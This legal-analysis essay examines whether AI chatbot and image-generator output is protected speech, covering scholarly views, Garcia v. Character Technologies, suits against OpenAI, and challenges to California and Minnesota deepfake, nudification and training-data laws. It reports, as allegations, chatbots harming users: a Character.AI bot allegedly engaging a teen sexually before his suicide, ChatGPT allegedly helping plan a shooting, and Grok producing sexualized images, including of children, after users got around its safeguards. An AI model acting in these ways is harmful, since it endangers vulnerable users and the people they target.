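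Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik reject even the comparison to speech. In *AI Outputs and the Limited Reach of the First Amendment* (Washburn Law Journal, 2024), they argue that a model only learns to produce text that statistically resembles its training data. The process, they write in a passage Salib quotes, involves "no ideas, thoughts, views or other creative elements." Salib agrees that AI output isn't protected speech but thinks this argument goes too far. Protesters who chant a familiar slogan are speaking, even though they aren't being creative. Models can also solve problems that weren't in their training data, and that reply has become stronger as models have improved.

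*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues instead from intent: a model predicts words without meaning to tell anyone anything, so its output is not speech and its users have at most a weak right to receive it. The paper makes an exception when a developer directs a model to produce a particular output, but it would leave virtually everything else that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude produce unprotected.

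Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy make a related proposal, "speech certainty." As the Columbia Journalism Review explains it, a speaker must know what he said when he said it, which rules out the output of most modern machine learning. Moses (2026), in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, prefers a simpler rule that would deny protection at the moment of generation because the output isn't human. He notes that the Supreme Court has never protected nonhuman speech without some connection to a user or receiver. But a chatbot usually writes in response to a user, who then reads the answer, so most disputed cases may have the connection Moses requires.

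Defenders of protection reply that courts presume words to be expressive, and Lyons (2026) concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. The presumption alone doesn't settle much, because it developed when people wrote all the words. The more serious problem for Atkinson and colleagues is that, if they were right, users would have little or no First Amendment claim against Volokh and colleagues' hypothetical ban on discussing abortion.

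### Could officials dictate the answers?

Sunstein's position is designed to avoid that result. He says a law forbidding AI from saying anything negative about the president would be plainly unconstitutional because it would violate the rights of the people who use AI. He would say the same of a law requiring the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to yes-or-no questions, to answer favorably whenever someone asked about the president's decisions.

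This approach would still allow a good deal of regulation. Fraud, libel and criminal solicitation remain unprotected when AI produces them, and Sunstein thinks a court could order a company to stop them. He would treat a ban on deepfakes as content-neutral because it depends on how someone made an image, not on what it shows. However, he also says it is unresolved whether the First Amendment protects people who want to hear from AI. His confidence about the presidential law therefore rests more on what he thinks courts should do than on what they have held.

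FIRE has a real example of an official objecting to chatbots' opinions. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after several chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded internal records about how the companies shaped their chatbots' answers, and suggested that the companies might be misleading consumers by presenting biased answers as neutral. His letters did not order the companies to change the ranking, so they were less drastic than censorship. But they still put legal pressure on the companies over an opinion about a president, which supports FIRE's point.

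Salib's approach offers some defense against this kind of pressure, because he says dislike of an opinion would not be a good enough reason to restrict it. But the law in *Mandel* singled out advocates of communism, and the government won. An official like Bailey can also say he is protecting consumers, which is a legitimate aim. A court that cared about political answers would have good reason to prefer Sunstein's approach.

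### A threshold from copyright law

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kate Crawford, a professor of communication, proposes that courts first ask how much a human contributed to the output. Copyright law already does this. In 2025, a federal appeals court held that an author must be human, in a case over Steven Thaler's attempt to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. When someone seeks copyright in work made with AI, the Copyright Office considers what the person contributed and how predictably the output followed from it.

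Crawford applies the two factors to several cases. A journalist who writes an op-ed and uses AI to tighten the prose would pass. An artist who chooses among hundreds of generated images would get protection for the selection and arrangement, but not for the images themselves. A campaign operative who tells a swarm of AI agents to write and post thousands of political messages would fail, because she contributed only the goal and couldn't have predicted the messages.

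Copyright is an awkward model for deciding whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. Its test may be too strict for that decision, even if it is reasonable for deciding who gets a monopoly. When the Copyright Office refuses to register a picture, everyone may still look at it and copy it. If a court refuses First Amendment protection, the state may be able to ban the picture altogether.

Another problem is proof. Crawford would presume that a person is speaking once that person shows a meaningful contribution, for instance through drafts or chat logs. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, warns that denying protection to AI output could burden human speech online, even though it sounds like a rule about machines. An anonymous blogger might have to hand over drafts to the officials she had criticized.

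Like other critics of the listener argument, Crawford notes that the main cases involved human speakers. She adds that in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue over the censorship of others merely because they wanted to hear the censored speakers. But a user whose chatbot is barred from answering her question has a much more specific complaint than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, and Crawford accepts that individuals could try to show such an interest. Her test is most persuasive for the swarm, whose messages nobody asked to receive, and less so for a private conversation, where a federal judge first had to consider the question.

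### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. She alleged that her son had become dependent on a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that the chatbot had engaged him in sexual conversations and had urged him to "come home" to it shortly before his death. Her claims included defective design, negligence and failure to warn.

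Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment bars liability for harm allegedly caused by speech and that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output. Courts had rejected similar suits against the makers of songs and games, and the company said a conversation with a chatbot deserved the same treatment.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go forward. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. She wrote that at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that they are. She allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas it expressed.

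This order is of limited use to either side. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue. Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and she could have returned to the question once there was evidence about how the app worked. Her order also doesn't bind other judges. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project brought the suit, argues that words and speech are different things and that only speech deserves protection, a distinction Conway left open. Barthold, in his paper for TechFreedom, says that Conway's reasoning was "in the teeth of law and logic."

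FIRE filed a brief urging immediate review by an appeals court, arguing that expression does not lose its protection because AI is involved. That review might have produced a ruling with authority in other courts. But in January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, and the case ended without resolving whether AI outputs are protected speech.

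### Liability for protected speech

Manheim and Atik fear that treating AI output as speech would probably stop courts from treating AI as a product or holding anyone liable for harmful answers. Lyons (2026) disagrees in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*. He argues that what matters is a law's aim and how enforcing it would affect speech. The First Amendment covers newspapers, for example, but people still sue them for defamation.

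A claim that a company failed to check ages or offer parental controls concerns the design of a product, and a court can often decide it without judging what the chatbot wrote. A claim that the chatbot's answers were harmful is more difficult to decide. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit declined to extend product liability to the ideas in a book, rejecting a suit by two people who had become seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. If AI output has full protection, a company could argue that the same rule applies to a chatbot's bad advice about mushrooms.

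The First Amendment doesn't always protect advice that helps a killer. In 1997 another federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, which an AI company will rarely do. A widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University in which her husband died. She has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI's request to dismiss a suit over the shooting also relies on ordinary tort law. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If a judge accepts that argument,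 OpenAI could win without a ruling on speech.

State governments can bring such suits too. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the suit probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows legislators which alleged problems they might ban. The First Amendment would matter less to a claim that a company lied about its chatbot's safety than to a claim about the chatbot's answers, because misleading advertising is unprotected no matter who wrote the chatbot's words.

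On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more injury suits against OpenAI in a California state court, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence, so the judges may again have to decide whether the claims concern how OpenAI built ChatGPT or what the chatbot wrote.

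## State deepfake and disclosure laws in court

Two of the main cases on election deepfakes began with the same video. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan," released a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls labeled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the video should be illegal. Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes that September, and Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

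### California's ban on election deepfakes

AB 2839 applied to people who made or shared digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. The law barred posting a fake of a candidate doing or saying something that never happened if it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Similar rules covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines. Anyone who received a fake could sue for damages, even over a repost. Satirists could post fakes only with a label saying the media had been manipulated.

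Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued a preliminary injunction in October 2024. On August 29, 2025, he ruled for Kohls and two other plaintiffs, including the satirical site The Babylon Bee, and made the injunction permanent. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) is a final ruling by the trial court and directly decides the First Amendment question.

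Mendez held that AB 2839 was content-based because it singled out speech about elections, and that it discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Both sides agreed that the law had to pass at least strict scrutiny, so he did not have to consider whether using AI made the videos less protected.

Mendez thought California had a compelling interest, and he pointed to the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay home. But he said the state already had defamation and privacy laws and could have passed a narrower law than this one. He suggested covering only falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or letting only candidates who were actually harmed sue. He also thought fact-checking might work. The plaintiffs' expert had cited X's Community Notes and Grok as examples. California's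 expert answered that fakes spread too fast for anyone to correct, which is a serious concern in the last days before a vote. Mendez said the state still hadn't shown that the alternatives would fail.

California also argued that *Moody* required Judge Mendez to weigh the law's valid uses against its invalid ones. Mendez replied that a law that discriminates on its face discriminates every time the state applies it. The Supreme Court has said this about viewpoint discrimination, but Mendez extended the point to distinctions between topics and speakers, where it is easier to dispute.

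The labeling requirement for satire also failed. Mendez treated it as compelled speech and applied strict scrutiny. In many videos the required text would have filled the whole screen, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." California offered to drop the font-size rule, but the requirement still failed because a rule that applied only to satire would leave more deceptive fakes unlabeled. The ruling makes it harder for states to defend laws that require satirists to label their work. It has much less bearing on laws that require AI companies to put a small, uniform mark on everything their software generates.

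Mendez also found the law too vague. At the hearing, the state's own lawyer wouldn't say whether the Harris video violated it.

The injunction stops state officials from enforcing AB 2839, but only against the named plaintiffs. Another satirist would have to sue or raise the same defense, and other judges don't have to follow Mendez's ruling.

### California's rules for platforms

AB 2655 required online platforms with at least a million users in California to remove or label election deepfakes that users reported. Platforms had 36 hours to answer a report and 72 hours to take down banned material. Mendez ruled against this law as well, but under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability as publishers of what their users post. He didn't rule on the First Amendment claims, as X Corp. acknowledges in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026).

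The August 2025 judgment permanently bars California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble, a video platform. The state then agreed not to enforce it against other services that Section 230 protects. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs on AB 2655 by March 2026. The court has apparently not ruled yet. X defends the judgment on Section 230 alone, but some other challengers also raise the First Amendment, so the court could rule on that issue.

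A win for X may not help AI developers much. Section 230 applies to information that someone else provided, and a company whose own model generated a deepfake would have trouble arguing that someone else provided it.

### Election deepfakes in Minnesota and Montana

Kohls also sued Minnesota, which makes it a crime to spread a deepfake to influence an election. The law applies only to fakes realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. The trial judge denied a preliminary injunction, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the denial in February 2026. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), both courts found that Kohls lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because he had labeled his video a parody and it therefore fell outside the law. In California, the state had said that a voter might have believed the same video, and Mendez relied on that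 statement in holding that AB 2839 covered it.

Kohls's co-plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, had reposted Musk's unlabeled version. But she waited 16 months after the law passed to sue, and the judges thought that someone facing irreparable harm would have moved faster. Neither court decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

In March 2026 the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a libertarian law firm, urged the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. Minnesota was still citing the February opinion as precedent in August, so the full court had apparently not set it aside. X has filed its own challenge to the same law. FindLaw reports that a judge rejected X's Section 230 claim in December 2025 for lack of standing and put its First Amendment claim on hold.

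In September 2026 a court enjoined Montana's election deepfake law over viewpoint discrimination, one of the faults Mendez had found in AB 2839. Legislators can fix that fault by covering flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. But the law would still be content-based, and the state would have to explain why a narrower one wouldn't work.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law aimed at companies whose software can undress people in photographs. A company may not let anyone use its service to make an image showing an "intimate part" that was not visible in the original photo, if a reasonable viewer would believe the body part belonged to an identifiable person. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages. The law exempts software that requires real technical or artistic skill from its user.

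Legislators had heard from three women whose trusted friend had made fake pornography of them. One of the women said he had done the same to more than 80 others. Legislators also received an estimate that an AI tool, which the state identifies as Grok, had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. Only one legislator in either chamber voted against the bill.

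xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of real people, and Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) notes that xAI has sued users who it says evaded Grok's safeguards. But it argues that the law is overbroad. The definition of "intimate part" comes from Minnesota's criminal code and includes the breast, buttocks and inner thigh, so the ban might cover shirtless men or people in swimwear. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law* describes one of the company's examples, a picture of the politicians JB Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The law also has no exception for people who consent. xAI calculates that a company whose users made 100,000 banned images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot's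 *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*.

### Is Grok a tool?

Minnesota's main answer is that xAI isn't speaking. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that Grok's image generator is a tool and that any speech belongs to its users. It cites *Corley* (the DVD case) and the *Garcia* order, which let claims over a chatbot's design go forward. It adds that xAI can't defend its users' rights because the company bans and even sues users who make nudified images.

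That last point holds for users who want fake pornography, but it is weaker for someone who wants a picture of two governors as sumo wrestlers, because xAI and that user both want the image to be legal. The tool argument also conflicts with Volokh and colleagues' comparison with a camera, since a law that stopped cameras from taking certain pictures would still restrict photographers.

The state also calls the ban content-neutral because it regulates a technology and leaves people free to make the same picture in Photoshop. But nobody can tell whether an AI image violates the law without looking at what it shows. The Photoshop argument also conflicts with the state's defense of satire. Minnesota says an image of a shirtless politician is allowed if it is made by hand, which suggests that a realistic AI version might not be. Elsewhere in the same brief, it says the law exempts all parody because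 parody isn't believable, but Kohls's experience in California shows that people do believe some parody.

Minnesota has a stronger argument that xAI can't meet the burden of a facial challenge. The First Amendment doesn't protect sexual images of real children or legally obscene images, so many applications of the law are plainly valid. xAI must show that the invalid applications are substantial compared with the valid ones, and the state says xAI offered only a handful of examples and no numbers. xAI states in its complaint that it made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in 2026. Those reports don't show how often Grok makes harmless images that the law would ban, but xAI must supply that evidence.

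The state is less careful about "revenge porn." It says such images are unprotected and cites a 2020 Minnesota Supreme Court decision, but that court treated them as protected speech and upheld the state's revenge porn law under strict scrutiny. The decision could still help Minnesota, since it shows that a law restricting such images can survive that test. But the revenge porn law applied only to people who knew, or should have known, that the person in the picture hadn't consented, and the nudification ban has no such requirement.

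### Liability without fault

Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can punish it. Minnesota imposes strict liability, so a company can owe the fine even if it tried to block the image and didn't know a user had got around its safeguards.

An AI company that faces strict liability may block harmless pictures too. The Supreme Court saw the same problem with booksellers in *Smith v. California*. xAI told the trial court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

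Minnesota replies that xAI plainly knows about the problem, since it counts the offending accounts and can switch the feature off. That distinguishes xAI from a bookseller, who didn't write the books. But this argument better justifies punishing a company that ignores known failures than one that misses a single image despite serious efforts to prevent it. Requiring knowledge or recklessness would probably make the law much easier to defend, but victims would find it harder to prove their cases.

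### The rulings on Minnesota's ban

On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a temporary restraining order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's two-page *Order* (2026) relies on xAI's delay, since the company sought emergency relief nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect.

On September 4, Frank also denied a preliminary injunction. He wrote that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that its delay "strongly suggests" there wasn't any. He added that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) confirms that he didn't decide whether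 the ban violates the First Amendment.

The Eighth Circuit reversed the practical result on October 2 by blocking the law while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, reports the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The order is surprising from a court that had held delay against Franson in February. Minnesota's brief cites another 2026 case in which the Eighth Circuit threw out an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a First Amendment claim.

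Judges who block a law during an appeal usually think the challenger has a decent chance of winning. The judges here may have been worried about the size of the fines, the breadth of the ban or the lack of any fault requirement. They gave no reasons, so it's unclear which of these concerned them, and their order doesn't establish that Grok's images are speech. The appeal was still pending in early November, when Kosseff wrote about it.

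### California's training-data law

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing in part that the law compels speech and would expose trade secrets.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. Unlike Frank, he found that the company hadn't shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about how the industry develops models. A company that says disclosure would reveal its secrets may need to identify them to the judge, at least in a sealed filing.

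AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates this ruling by calling it the first federal ruling "upholding" a state AI transparency law. The case continues, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* notes. Bernal wrote that xAI might still prevail, so better evidence could change the outcome.

xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and in July California asked that court to affirm. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's argument that the law advances "an important governmental interest," which is the language of intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, California would have to show that the summaries really help the public without demanding much more than they need to. The Zauderer test would be easier for the state, because a list of data sources is factual information about the company's own product. xAI would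 have the best chance under strict scrutiny, since it could argue that California should try something less intrusive first.

### What this means for AI safety plans

California also requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and other states have passed similar laws. If courts uphold AB 2013 because it requires plain facts about a product, that reasoning would cover only part of a safety plan. It would cover the tests a company ran and their results, but not the company's explanation of which risks count as catastrophic and how much risk is acceptable, because those are opinions on questions that experts dispute.

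The Ninth Circuit has been wary of laws that make companies give such opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined content such as hate speech and disinformation. Mendez cited that decision for the rule that even a pure transparency law faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. An AI company could make the same argument against a law that requires it to write about catastrophic risk.

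According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in November 2026 that California could require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If judges treat AI laws similarly, requirements to report test results and safety incidents should be fairly secure, while requirements to forecast distant dangers will be easier to challenge.

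States have a good reply, which is that most safety-plan laws let a company choose its own approach and then require it to tell the public what it chose. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument about social media companies' moderation policies. A legislature that wants its law to survive should therefore ask companies what they do and avoid making them adopt the state's view of how dangerous their models are. A duty to run tests or admit an auditor should be even easier to defend because it mostly regulates conduct.

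### Speakers, tools and procedure

Only the AB 2839 case was decided on the basis of human expression. Kohls chose the target, made the video and posted it himself, so the AI voice was just part of how he made his joke. Even Salib, who denies that AI output is protected speech, accepts that people who publish it adopt it as their own speech. Mendez wrote that "novel mediums of speech" deserve equal protection, but he was protecting satirists and did not have to decide whether an AI model's answer to a private user is protected.

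Most of the remaining rulings rested on other grounds. The courts rejected Kohls and Franson's request in Minnesota because of standing and delay, and Frank denied xAI's request for lack of irreparable harm. A court struck down AB 2655 under Section 230. AB 2013 concerns what a company must say about its training data, so Bernal could rule on it without deciding whether anything Grok writes is speech.

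None of these courts had to decide whether AI output itself is protected. xAI's appeal in Minnesota is the most likely to raise the question, because the state first argues that an image generator is a tool and that its maker expresses nothing. The judges could still avoid the question by ruling on xAI's delay, or by holding that a state can't impose fines of this size on a company that didn't know about the image.
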